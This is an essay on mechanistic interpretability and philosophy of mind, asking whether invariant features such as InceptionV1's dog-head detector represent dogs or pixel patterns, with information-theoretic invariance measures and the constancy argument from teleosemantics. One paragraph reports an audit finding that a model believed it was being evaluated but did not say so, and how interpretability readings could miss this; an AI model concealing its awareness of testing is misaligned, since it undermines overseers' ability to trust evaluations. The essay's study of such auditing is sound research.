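# Do stable features in neural networks represent external categories?

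## What is being asked: features, categories and content

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens in those layers, and researchers in the field keep finding internal units that respond to a recognisable category of thing. A unit that responds to dogs, for example, may keep responding when the dog turns its head or the lighting changes. Units in language models can also keep responding when the wording, or even the language, changes. It is hard to establish that the first unit represents dogs, because it might just respond reliably to patterns that pictures of dogs share. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades over what makes a brain state about something, and most hold that responding reliably to a thing is not enough to make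 the state about it.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a "pose-invariant dog head detector" in InceptionV1, an image classifier that has to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog. The network builds this detector over three layers from two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and units further along respond to either direction. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because training could have reached pose invariance much more simply, with a unit that fires for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Two units can therefore respond equally steadily across poses for different reasons.

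### Three things called a feature

When the network processes an image $x$, each neuron in a layer produces a number, its activation. A layer of $d$ neurons therefore produces a vector $a(x)$ in a $d$-dimensional activation space, which later layers take as input. Researchers use the word "feature" for three kinds of unit. The first is a single neuron, which is one coordinate $a_i(x)$. The second is a direction in the space, a weighted combination of neurons $w \cdot a(x)$; a neuron is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. The third is a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. An SAE unit also corresponds to a direction in the original network, which is why, as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains, researchers could shift the activations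 of the language model Claude along its "Golden Gate Bridge" direction until its output was about nothing else.

Researchers moved beyond neurons because many neurons seemed to respond to a mixture of things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed in small networks how this can happen. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions, and the interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Dictionary units do seem to differ from neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) studied an SAE with about a million units and found that 82% of the sampled units had no neuron in any earlier layer whose activation correlated with theirs above 0.3. The choice of unit is still disputed. Cammarata, who helped lead the InceptionV1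 work, argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field misread the early evidence and that most neurons have one main function after all. The puzzle about dogs arises on either view, because it applies to any unit that somebody has labelled "dog".

Researchers have not settled on a general definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three. "Any function of the input" is too broad, because it would count a mixture of cat and car as a feature. "A property that humans understand" is too narrow, because a protein-folding network might detect a chemical structure that no one has yet recognised. They used the third, a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a more minimal definition, in which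 a feature is a subspace of the network's internal space and further evidence is needed to show that it means anything.

### Vehicle and content

These definitions differ in breadth and also in what kind of thing they take a feature to be. A subspace is part of the network, whereas a property of the input is not. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) attribute the confusion to a distinction that philosophers routinely draw and interpretability papers tend to omit, between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what the representation is about. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

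Williams had earlier collected examples of this confusion in a post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. Olah and colleagues write that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles, since weights connect parts of a network. Elsewhere in the same essay they write of "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues mostly use "feature" for content, such as the colour red or a dog snout, but they also call curve detectors features, and those are parts of a network.

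It is clearer to use "feature" for the internal unit and to ask separately what content, if any, it has. Some researchers look for the part of the network that carries a given content, which may be a neuron or a direction. Others try to work out what that part is about. Finding the part does little to establish what it is about, because a researcher can locate a unit labelled "dog" exactly, and identify the weights that feed it, without knowing whether it is about dogs.

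Content matters because it determines when a state is correct. Suppose the unit fires at a photograph of a plush toy. If its content is that a dog's head is present, the activation is inaccurate. If its content is that the image contains a certain arrangement of eye-like and snout-like shapes, the activation is accurate, although the vehicle is exactly the same.

### From the animal to the pixels

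Dogs are an external category, a kind of thing in the world. A class of dog images is different because its members are images rather than animals. Nuisance variation is any difference in the input that doesn't change category membership. It includes pose, lighting and background in images, and wording and language in text.

Neuroscientists work with much the same distinction. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) separate the feature of interest $s$ from other, "nuisance" features $n$, such as an image's contrast or the angle of view, and ask how a neural response $r$ depends on each. (Their "features" are properties of the environment, so they belong on the content side.) A category fits this scheme as a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a dog is present. The response is invariant to $n$ if, once $s$ is fixed, $n$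 makes no further difference to $r$. Which features count as nuisances depends on the choice of $s$. Pose is a nuisance for the dog-head unit, but the left-facing units that feed into it respond partly to pose.

A chain of causes runs from any external category to an activation. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) describe the chain for a person who sees a dog. The dog reflects light, which projects onto the retina and causes activity in the brain. For InceptionV1, the last stages are a camera sensor, a grid of pixels and a vector of activations. For a language model, the chain is longer and passes through people who met dogs or read about them and wrote sentences. These sentences reach the model as tokens, which are fragments of text. The dog is the distal cause of the activation, and the pixels or tokens are the proximal cause.

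Normally, every link in the chain from dog to light to pixels varies along with the activation. InceptionV1's dog unit fires when there is a dog, but it also fires when there is a certain pattern of light and a certain pattern of pixels, so its firing doesn't single out the dog as what it represents. After training, the unit's activation also depends only on the pixels. If the pixels are the same, the activation is the same, whether the camera was pointing at a dog or at a very good print of one. We can therefore always describe the unit purely in terms of images, however many poses and scenes it covers. Anyone who favours the distal reading, on which the unit represents dogs themselves, needs a reason to prefer a description that refers to something beyond the image.

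### What "represents" commits one to

The question is trivial in one sense of "representation". The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a representation as the vector space formed by a layer's activations, and by that definition every layer of every network is a representation. Landau and Keren call this the engineering sense, in which a representation is an internal encoding of data that a model can use. Such an encoding can be compact or wasteful, and good or bad for a given task, but it can't be false.

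Williams and colleagues use a stricter, philosophical sense, in which a representation is a component whose function is to encode information about things outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. Such a component has content and can misrepresent those things. Williams and colleagues suspect that machine-learning researchers chose the word "representation" because they assume activations play some such role, even when they apply the word to any pattern of activation.

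The two senses are easy to confuse. Landau and Keren's example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. As models grow, their internal arrangements of the same inputs become more similar, even across images and text, and Huh and colleagues proposed that the models are converging on a single underlying reality. The measurements concern encodings in the engineering sense, and Landau and Keren object that a match between two arrangements doesn't determine what either is about. They also cite later work by Gröger and colleagues, in which many of the alignments disappeared after a correction for the chance similarities that larger models produce, though their objection about content doesn't depend on that result.

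In the philosophical sense, "does this feature represent dogs?" is really three questions:

1. Does the feature represent anything, so that its activation can be correct or mistaken, or does it only vary along with things?
2. If it has content, does that content lie outside the input, or is it a pattern in the pixels or tokens?
3. If the content lies outside, is it the category itself, or something that usually goes with it, such as fur or a snout?

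An experiment can bear on one of these without bearing on the others. Neuron 4b:409 of InceptionV1 fires for photographs of dog heads. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asks how anyone knows that it isn't a snout detector with a wide field of view, or a detector for some fur texture that occurs only on heads. He points to feature visualization, which alters an image step by step to push the neuron's activation as high as possible, so that whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation. The resulting image showed a snout, eyes and fur in a global arrangement, which Olah reads as more like a dog head than either alternative. This is decent evidence against those two alternatives, but it doesn't bear on whether the neuron's content lies outside the input. The image is synthetic and doesn't depict an actual dog, so one of the neuron's strongest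 possible responses is an error if the neuron represents dogs, but correct if it represents a visual pattern.

Even when a feature represents something external, it can be unclear which thing it represents. Olah and colleagues call their unit a dog head detector in one line and a dog detector in the next. A photograph of a dog with its head hidden behind a sofa would help distinguish the two. Pohl and colleagues show how an experimenter can miss a correlate entirely. Suppose someone looks for a neural response to the ripeness of apples and uses a variety in which the ripe ones are red and the unripe ones green. A response to colour will then pass every test for a response to ripeness. Apples that are ripe but still green would separate the two, but an experimenter who hadn't thought of colour would have no reason to look for them.

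### Two meanings of "stable"

A feature may be stable in the sense that its response stays the same across nuisance variation, as the dog unit's does across poses. Interpretability papers also call a feature stable in a different sense, when researchers find it again after repeating the training or the analysis. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this second kind of stability by training 96 SAEs on the same activations from the language model GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run's dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

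The two kinds of stability are loosely correlated. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of features that almost never reappeared, against 11.3% for features that nearly always did. The descriptions of the latter more often referred to phrases or broader groups of meanings. But some reproducible features fire on a single word, and such a feature could reappear in run after run yet not fire on a translation of the text. Failure to reappear is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that different runs often divide the same region of activation space differently.

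Reproducibility also doesn't show which of several correlated properties a feature represents. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four different vision architectures, which suggests that such features form reliably. But they warn that two networks could have highly correlated features that differ in important ways, such as a fur texture detector in one and a dog body detector in the other. The claim that a feature represents dogs relies on a different kind of stability, invariance, which means that the unit keeps responding to dogs while everything else in the picture changes.

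### What a label reports

Most people know features through their labels, which another language model usually writes when the model being studied is large. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the procedure at the AI company Anthropic. The labelling model reads samples of text that activate the feature, writes a description, and then uses it to predict the feature's activation on other samples. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Labels for image features usually come from the images that most activate each feature, which *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) calls "correlated visual evidence". It proposes instead to switch the feature on while the model processes a blank white image and have the model describe the result.

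A high score shows that the label predicts when the feature fires. Joshi and colleagues point out that readers also take it to show that the feature corresponds to the concept in the label. A label can also leave out how the feature affects the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, note that features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects on a model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

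Developers now use readings of this general kind to decide whether a model is safe to release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated activations into plain sentences during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They report cases, supported by independent methods, in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. An auditor who reads "this is a test" off an activation has to know whether the state is about the model's situation or about text that resembles a test. If the state only tracks test-like text, it would not appear in a test realistic enough to pass for ordinary work, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model had not noticed the test.

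## Invariance: how it is defined, measured and produced

If a unit keeps responding to dogs while everything else changes, its response must depend on whether a dog is present and, given that, on nothing else. Pohl and colleagues quantify both requirements, where $s$ is again the category (dog or no dog), $n$ a nuisance feature and $r$ the response.

The numbers come from information theory. The entropy $H(s)$ measures how uncertain someone is about $s$ before learning anything else; if half of the images show dogs, it is 1 bit. The conditional entropy $H(s|r)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $r$. The mutual information $I(s;r) = H(s) - H(s|r)$ is therefore the amount of uncertainty that $r$ removes. Four of the scores that Pohl and colleagues build from these quantities matter here, and each runs from 0 to 1:

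- Sensitivity, $I(s;r)/H(s)$, is the share of the uncertainty about the category that the response removes. At 1, anyone who knew the response could name the category without error.
- Specificity, $I(s;r)/H(r)$, is the share of the response's own variability that the category accounts for.
- Invariance is $1 - I(n;r|s)/H(r|s)$. Here $H(r|s)$ is the variability left in the response once we fix the category, and $I(n;r|s)$ is the part of it that the nuisance feature explains.
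- Conditional sensitivity, $I(s;r|n)/H(s|n)$, is sensitivity with the nuisance feature held fixed. It measures, for example, how well the response separates dogs from other things among images that all have the same background.

In medical testing, "sensitivity" and "specificity" mean the true-positive and true-negative rates, which are mathematically quite different from these scores.

A response can carry all the information about a category and still score low on the other measures. For example, a unit might stay silent when there is no dog and otherwise respond at one of four equally common levels, depending on which way the dog faces. Its response always shows whether a dog is present, so its sensitivity is 1. But half of the variability in its response reflects the dog's direction, so its specificity is 0.5. Its invariance to direction is 0, because direction explains all of the variation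 in its response among dogs.

(The framework also includes functionality, which is whether later processing uses the response.)

### A dog unit, a grass unit and a coin

Suppose half the images in a set show dogs, and 80% of the dogs but only 20% of the other subjects are on grass. Let $n$ indicate whether there is grass. We can compare three units that either fire or stay silent. The dog unit is right about whether there is a dog 90% of the time, and its errors are random. The grass unit fires whenever there is grass, and the coin unit fires at random on half of the images.

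| Unit | Agrees with "dog" | Sensitivity | Invariance to grass | Conditional sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog unit | 90% | 0.53 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Grass unit | 80% | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin unit | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the dog unit, uncertainty about the category starts at 1 bit. Knowing the unit's response makes someone 90% sure of the category, which removes 0.53 bits and leaves 0.47. The unit's errors are equally common on and off grass, so grass explains none of the variation in response within a category, and invariance is 1. Conditional sensitivity is slightly lower than sensitivity because the background already gives some information about the category. Once we know whether there is grass, only 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, and the response removes half of that, 0.36 bits.

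The dog unit fires more often on images with grass (74%) than on those without (26%). This doesn't count against its invariance, because the difference is entirely due to dogs being on grass so often.

The grass unit shows why agreement with a label is weak evidence. It matches "dog" on four images out of five, so an experimenter who looked only at its accuracy might call it a mediocre dog detector. But when we hold the background fixed, it carries no information about dogs. The coin unit is perfectly invariant because it ignores everything, including grass, so an invariance score is useful only if the unit is also sensitive to the category.

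The invariance formula gives odd results for very good units because it measures what share of the variation within a category is due to a nuisance, not how large that variation is. If a unit fires for every dog and for nothing else, its response doesn't vary within the category, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score. A nearly ideal unit can score very badly. Suppose a unit fires for all dogs except the one in a hundred that is upside down, and never for anything else. Its sensitivity is 0.96, but its invariance to being upside down is 0, because that nuisance explains all of the little variation within the category.

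Every score also depends on which nuisance features the experimenter included, as the case of the ripe red apples showed. Suppose the experimenter had recorded lighting instead of grass, and lighting was unrelated to where the dogs were. The grass unit would then have had a sensitivity of 0.28 and an invariance of 1, and it would have looked like a weak dog unit that is invariant to lighting.

This dependence is greater in an artificial network than in a brain. A trained image classifier normally has no internal noise, so when the dog unit errs "at random", some unrecorded property of the image must be the cause. If $n$ included every property of the image, it would explain all of the remaining variation, and any unit that varied at all within a category would have an invariance of 0. Calling a unit invariant therefore makes sense only if we specify what it is invariant to, such as pose or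 lighting.

We could also define $s$ as whether the image contains a dog-like arrangement of shapes, instead of whether a dog was in front of the camera. If the two always occur together in the test images, every score in the table stays the same. The scores can rule out grass as what the unit tracks, but we can't use them to tell whether it tracks the animal or the pattern unless some test images have one without the other.

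### How networks produce invariance

The later layers of a network can't contain more information about an image's category, such as "dog", than the pixels do. By the data processing inequality, mutual information can't increase along a causal chain, so the layers can only discard that information or change its form.

Part of this change comes from the architecture. In a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, a small filter slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. A filter for vertical edges therefore responds to a vertical edge anywhere in the image, although the location of the response moves with the edge. Max-pooling then passes on only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. If the activations at four neighbouring positions are 0, 3, 0 and 1, the pooled value is 3. If the edge moves by one position and the activations become 0, 0,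 3 and 1, the pooled value is still 3. The next layer's filters work on these pooled values, so tolerance to small shifts builds up from layer to layer.

In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner traces this design to two kinds of cell that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells respond to an edge at one position, while complex cells take input from many simple cells and respond to the edge over a range of positions. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in his 1979 network, Neocognitron.

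Pooling over positions gives tolerance only to position. A network can also combine the outputs of different filters, and then training determines which variations it tolerates. The dog head detector in InceptionV1, with its separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, has roughly this structure.

The result can also be described geometrically, for a whole layer at once. A layer's response to one photograph of a dog is a point in activation space. The point moves when the dog turns, and all the points the dog can produce make up its "object manifold" (Chung, 2017, *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*). DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, used the term "object tangling" for the difficulty these manifolds create. In the pixels, a dog seen from the front may be closer to a cat seen from the front than to the same dog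 seen from behind. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, compared the manifolds of different objects to sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Successive processing stages unfold the sheets until a flat boundary can separate all the dogs from all the cats. A single unit that takes a weighted sum and applies a threshold can draw such a boundary.

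In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) measured this unfolding in AlexNet, an image classifier. They calculated each manifold's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which it spreads, and its effective radius relative to the distance between manifolds. From the early layers to the last feature layer, the dimension fell from more than 80 to roughly 20, and the radius from more than 1.4 to 0.8. The same architecture with random weights showed very little improvement, so most of the unfolding came from training.

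If the layer were fully invariant, each manifold would shrink to a single point with a radius of zero, so AlexNet's manifolds, with a radius of 0.8, are far from invariant. According to the theory that Cohen and colleagues use, a flat boundary can separate even manifolds that extend without limit in $D$ directions, provided that the layer has about $D + 1/2$ neurons for each object. A network can therefore tell dogs from cats without full invariance, even when its response to dogs varies a great deal.

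Buckner thinks that this kind of processing answers an old question about abstract ideas. John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene but "all and none of these at once", and George Berkeley ridiculed the notion that anyone could picture such a triangle. On Buckner's reading, the general idea can be a region of a transformed space in which very different triangles lie close together, rather than a picture. Buckner calls the process that creates such regions "transformational abstraction". It is a series of transformations, learned from examples, that make the representation increasingly tolerant of nuisance variation.

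Buckner prefers tolerance to invariance because of categories like chair. The size of a set stays the same however its members are reordered, but no property stays the same through every change from one chair to another. Chairs resemble each other in overlapping ways, and some are better examples than others. He therefore makes abstraction a matter of degree. One format is more abstract than another, relative to a range of classification tasks, if it is more tolerant of the nuisance variation in those tasks. This seems a better standard than perfect invariance because it rates the unit that misses only upside-down dogs very highly, which is surely right.

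Still, Buckner's definition of transformational abstraction concerns success at sorting inputs, and a network could sort photographs as images without representing the objects in them. Buckner says explicitly that he is not offering an account of concepts with objective standards of correctness. So even if a network performs transformational abstraction very well, its chair region might represent either chairs or a class of chair images.

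### Keeping the nuisance information

It is tempting to think of abstraction as throwing details away, but much of the nuisance information survives. Buckner cites a 2016 study by Ha Hong and colleagues, who found that information about nuisance variables was most accessible in the deepest layers of networks trained to tell objects apart. (The deepest layers can't contain more of it than the pixels, by the data processing inequality, but it can be easier to read out there.)

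Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, distinguish two ways in which a layer can stop pose from interfering with identity. The layer can be invariant, so that changing the pose hardly changes the activations. Or it can be factorized, so that changing the pose does change the activations, but in directions that other variables such as identity don't use. They measure factorization as

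$$1 - \frac{V_{\text{shared}}}{V_{\text{pose}}},$$

where $V_{\text{pose}}$ is the variance in the layer's activations when only the pose changes. $V_{\text{shared}}$ is the part of that variance that falls within the directions that carry most of the variation due to everything else. Their invariance score differs from that of Pohl and colleagues, because it compares the size of the variance due to pose with the variance due to other changes.

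One study used 100 scenes and made ten versions of each scene for each of four variables: the object's pose, the background, the lighting and the camera viewpoint. It compared how the final layers of many trained vision models and an untrained network responded to these images. Training increased factorization for all four variables. It typically increased invariance to background and lighting but decreased invariance to pose and viewpoint. The final layers of trained models were thus relatively more affected by pose than those of an untrained network, even though the trained models are far better at recognising objects.

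Some of these variables only loosely match their names. Lindsey and Issa varied "lighting" by changing an image's brightness, contrast and colours, and "viewpoint" by cropping it. Both edits change only the pixels and leave the scene as it was. The results for pose are more informative about whether a feature tracks something beyond the image, because Lindsey and Issa did rotate the objects.

Another test used recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys to measure how much factorization matters. A mathematical rotation of the data lined up the differences between objects with the differences within each object. This left invariance unchanged, but a decoder became much worse at identifying the objects. So invariance alone could not explain why identity was easy to read from these neurons.

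Because of factorization, whether a network counts as invariant can depend on which unit is measured. When a dog turns round, a layer's overall response may change a lot, and so may the response of every neuron in it, while the activation along one direction in the layer's activation space hardly changes. Someone who tested the neurons would correctly report that their responses depend on pose, and someone who tested that direction would correctly report almost no change.

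### Reliable answers without invariant units

A network's answers can also be stable when its units are not. *Learning robust visual representations* reports that the activations of networks trained to categorise objects are not robust to the transformations developers commonly apply to training images, although these transformations preserve the object's identity. A network could still give a stable answer if some of its units responded to clear images of dogs, others responded to blurred ones, and both counted towards the answer "dog".

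In *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020) found a way to distinguish this patchwork from real invariance. They trained networks on images of many categories but transformed the images, for example by blurring them, in only some of the categories. Then they tested the networks on transformed images from all of them. A network with units whose responses blur doesn't change should recognise blurred images from any category, including categories whose training images were all sharp. A network that has learned separate routes for blurred images should succeed only on the categories whose training images were blurred.

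The study applied 12 transformations, including blur, noise, rotation and colour changes, to face photographs labelled by person, and four of the 12 to ImageNet's photographs of objects. When only a few categories appeared transformed in training, the networks recognised transformed images of those categories almost perfectly but did badly on transformed images of the others. They had apparently learned to use the transformation as a clue to the category. For example, if only one person appears blurred in training, blur alone identifies that person. The networks also tended to mistake transformed images from the other categories for members of the few categories seen transformed in training.

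As more categories appeared transformed in training, accuracy on the remaining categories rose. To check whether invariance was behind this, Jang and colleagues also measured individual neurons. If $f(x)$ is a neuron's activation for an image and $f(T(x))$ its activation for the transformed version, the score for that image is

$$1 - \left|\frac{f(T(x)) - f(x)}{f(T(x)) + f(x)}\right|.$$

A neuron whose activation drops from 0.8 to 0.4 scores 0.67, and one whose activation drops to 0 scores 0. The score was averaged only over images that activated the neuron, because a neuron that is inactive both times is invariant for the same uninteresting reason as the coin unit.

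Invariance rose along with accuracy on the categories that the network had never seen transformed, but accuracy on the categories it had seen transformed did not depend on invariance. Once the training set included enough transformed categories, invariance was nearly the same for both groups. This is good evidence that the neurons had learned something about blur in general, not just about blurred versions of particular things.

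Invariance grew about twice as much for local changes such as blur as for geometric changes such as rotation, which move an object's parts around. For rotation, accuracy on the held-out categories rose by only a few percent. Some neurons specialised in rotated images and others in upright ones, with many in between. Pose is the nuisance that matters most for the dog unit, so these results are a reason to doubt that the unit's stability reflects a general ability to discount pose.

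Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained three common kinds of network on handwritten digits rotated to eight angles, leaving out only the upright view of one digit, such as 5. The networks did far worse on upright 5s than on other new images, and more than a thousand passes through the training data did not help. Performance improved when the training set included more angles, so that some were closer to the missing view.

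Perin and Deny analyse very wide networks mathematically as machines that classify an image by its similarity to the training images. Such a machine can classify a view missing from training when the categories are far apart and the views within each category are close together, because the missing view's nearest neighbours are then other views of the same thing rather than views of something else. Training on rotated views of all the other digits does not help by itself. They conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their designers did not build in.

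Other evidence is mixed. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, found that networks trained on unbalanced data were much less invariant on categories with few examples, even to changes such as lighting that affect all categories alike. But *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) reports considerable transfer. Convolutional networks trained on transformed images of as few as 50 objects from 10 classes could handle the same transformations in new classes. When choosing among five options (chance is 20%), they were right about 90% of the time for changes such as rotation, size and brightness, and about 70% of the time for viewpoint.

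The different designs may explain some of the disagreement. In the experiments of Jang and colleagues and of Perin and Deny, the network had to name a category it had learned from a restricted set of views, so it could already have associated the category with those views. The 2021 experiments tested classes that were absent from training, so the network could not have learned such an association. However, viewpoint was also the hardest change in those experiments.

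An ordinary dog unit is trained on photographs that show dogs from nearly every side. It might use something general about how objects look as they turn, or it might link many familiar, closely spaced views of dogs. Testing it on more photographs of dogs will not distinguish between these two explanations.

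## From invariance to the world outside: the argument from constancy

Very different grids of pixels produce the same activation in the dog unit, whether it discounts pose in general or links many familiar views. Several philosophers have treated this many-to-one pattern as the best reason for taking a state to be about the world. A photograph of a white terrier on snow and one of a black Labrador on a sofa have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel, but a dog was in front of the camera both times. If the unit is about any one thing, the dog seems the best candidate.

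The argument has three premises:

1. Many proximal patterns produce the state, and these patterns have no simple proximal property in common.
2. They do have a distal cause in common.
3. A state's content is its least disjunctive normal cause.

The state therefore represents the distal cause. A cause is "normal" if it is the kind that operated when the state acquired its function, through natural selection or, for a network, through training. A cause is "disjunctive" if describing it takes a list of alternatives, such as "this pattern, or that one, or that one".

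### The toad and the worm

Philosophers developed the argument to repair a theory of animal perception, and their standard example is a toad. When a worm crawls past, T5(2) cells in the toad's midbrain fire, and the toad usually snaps. According to the philosopher Karen Neander, a perceptual state represents whatever the system producing it has the function of responding to. The system has that function if earlier systems of its type responded in the same way and natural selection favoured them partly because they did.

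As Balthazar explains in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, this gives the cells too many contents. The toad responds to worms by responding to patterns of light on its retina. Neander accepts that when selection favours doing one thing by doing another, it favours both. Responding to worms and responding to the retinal patterns are therefore both functions of the toad's visual system. The same reasoning applies to the dog unit, if training gives it a function, because the unit responds to dogs by responding to pixels. The distality problem is to explain why such a state represents the distal object and not something nearer in the causal chain. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson (2019) separates this problem from the "vertical" problem of which property the state attributes to the object. Even if the toad's state is about the worm, it might represent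 the worm as a worm, as food, or as something small and elongated that moves along its own length.

Neander's solution to the distality problem relied on an asymmetry. A worm-shaped image on the retina carries information about the worm, but the worm carries no information about the image, so the worm is the content. Garson recounts Peter Schulte's objection, an invented case in which certain insects turn red whenever they eat potassium, and toads evolved to snap only at the red ones because they need potassium. Redness carries information about potassium, so by Neander's rule the toad's state could mean that potassium-rich food is present, even though Neander wanted to limit perceptual content to surface properties such as colour and shape.

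In *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018), Schulte relies on constancy mechanisms instead. A constancy mechanism turns widely varying proximal inputs into one response that tracks a single distal property. The toad has one for size. Its T5(2) cells respond to an elongated object 1 cm high whether the object's image is 2° high (at a distance of about 29 cm) or 32° high (at less than 2 cm). The object is present every time, but no one type of retinal pattern is, so Schulte counts only the object as the normal cause.

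Schulte added two conditions. If several causes are always present, the content is the most natural of them, meaning the least disjunctive. If several are equally natural, the content is the most immediate cause. The toad's state therefore means that there is a red speck, not a potassium-rich snack.

Experiments on frogs show why size constancy seemed important. *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* (Adams and Maher, 2017) quotes Schulte's summary of them. Around 1960, scientists thought that the frog's feeding response came almost entirely from retinal cells that respond to small, dark, moving spots, nicknamed "bug detectors". Later experiments showed that frogs usually ignore small retinal spots that come from large, distant objects and respond to large spots that come from small, close ones, so describing the response in terms of spots on the retina had led to wrong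 predictions.

### Dretske's and Burge's versions

Fred Dretske had used the same idea earlier, in a more general form. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) points out that endlessly many sensory inputs can have the same cognitive outcome without sharing any physical property that we could identify from the inputs alone. To say what causes the outcome, we have to mention the information the inputs carry. For example, a child learning what a bird is sees birds of many colours and shapes in many positions, and comes to respond to them all in the same way. For Dretske, the child's internal state means "bird" because it developed through learning to encode the information that something is a bird.

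Dretske's 1986 essay *Misrepresentation*, which Garson defends, applies this to the distality problem. Some bacteria detect north only with an internal magnet, and Dretske conceded that nothing settles whether their state is about north or about something more proximal. But suppose that an animal can detect a snake by sight or by sound, and that either is enough to produce the same internal state. The only non-arbitrary answer is that this state is about the snake, because the visual pattern and the sound produce it equally well.

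Tyler Burge made the boldest claim, holding in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that constancies are both necessary and sufficient for perceptual representation. Adams and Maher explain the idea with a square table. Any retinal image of it could also have come from a table of a different shape seen at a different angle. The visual system settles on one shape through what Burge calls "formation principles", law-like processes that favour the causes most likely in the perceiver's normal surroundings. According to Burge, this process separates what happens at the sense organ from what is in the world, which is why the resulting state can be accurate or inaccurate about the table.

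Which version is right matters for the dog unit. Dretske requires only that many inputs lead to one state, so a large stock of linked views would be enough. It is less clear that such a stock amounts to a formation principle, because a principle for working out shape should apply to objects the perceiver has never seen, and linked views might be only a long list of particular cases.

### Do the inputs share a pattern after all?

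Balthazar tests premise 1 by examining how a constancy mechanism could work, using surface colour as an example. The amount of light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on the light falling on the surface multiplied by the share it reflects. A grey surface in bright light can therefore send the eye as much light as a white surface in dim light. One mechanism that vision scientists have proposed treats the brightest region in view as white and judges the other regions relative to it.

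Suppose that a white surface, which reflects all of the light, is next to a grey one, which reflects half.

| Lighting | Light falling on white / grey | Light reaching the eye from white / grey | Which looks white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and even | 6 / 6 | 6 / 3 | White surface |
| Dim and even | 3 / 3 | 3 / 1.5 | White surface |
| Uneven | 3 / 9 | 3 / 4.5 | Grey surface |

When the even light dims, the white surface reflects half as much light but still looks white, which is an example of colour constancy. The two inputs differ in absolute terms, as premise 1 requires, but they share a relational property, since the same region is the brightest in both. Under uneven light, the grey surface becomes the brightest region, and the mechanism classifies it as white. So the response follows this proximal property in all three scenes, but follows the surface's real colour in only two.

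Balthazar concludes that responding to the brightest region is as much a function of the visual system as responding to white surfaces. Real mechanisms are more complicated, but Balthazar argues that in the leading models, too, some feature of the proximal input stands in for the distal property.

The dog unit may work in a similar way. The arrangement of snout, eyes and fur that most excites neuron 4b:409 is also a relational property, so it can stay the same when size and brightness change, as the ranking of the two surfaces does. The images that activate a unit in a network also always share at least one proximal property, because they all produce an activation above the threshold under the network's fixed calculation. Writing this property down might take millions of numbers, but it matches the unit's firing perfectly, which the presence of dogs does not. Premise 1 is therefore true of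 a network only if it includes the word "simple", and the argument depends on whether "dog" is simpler than the best description of the images.

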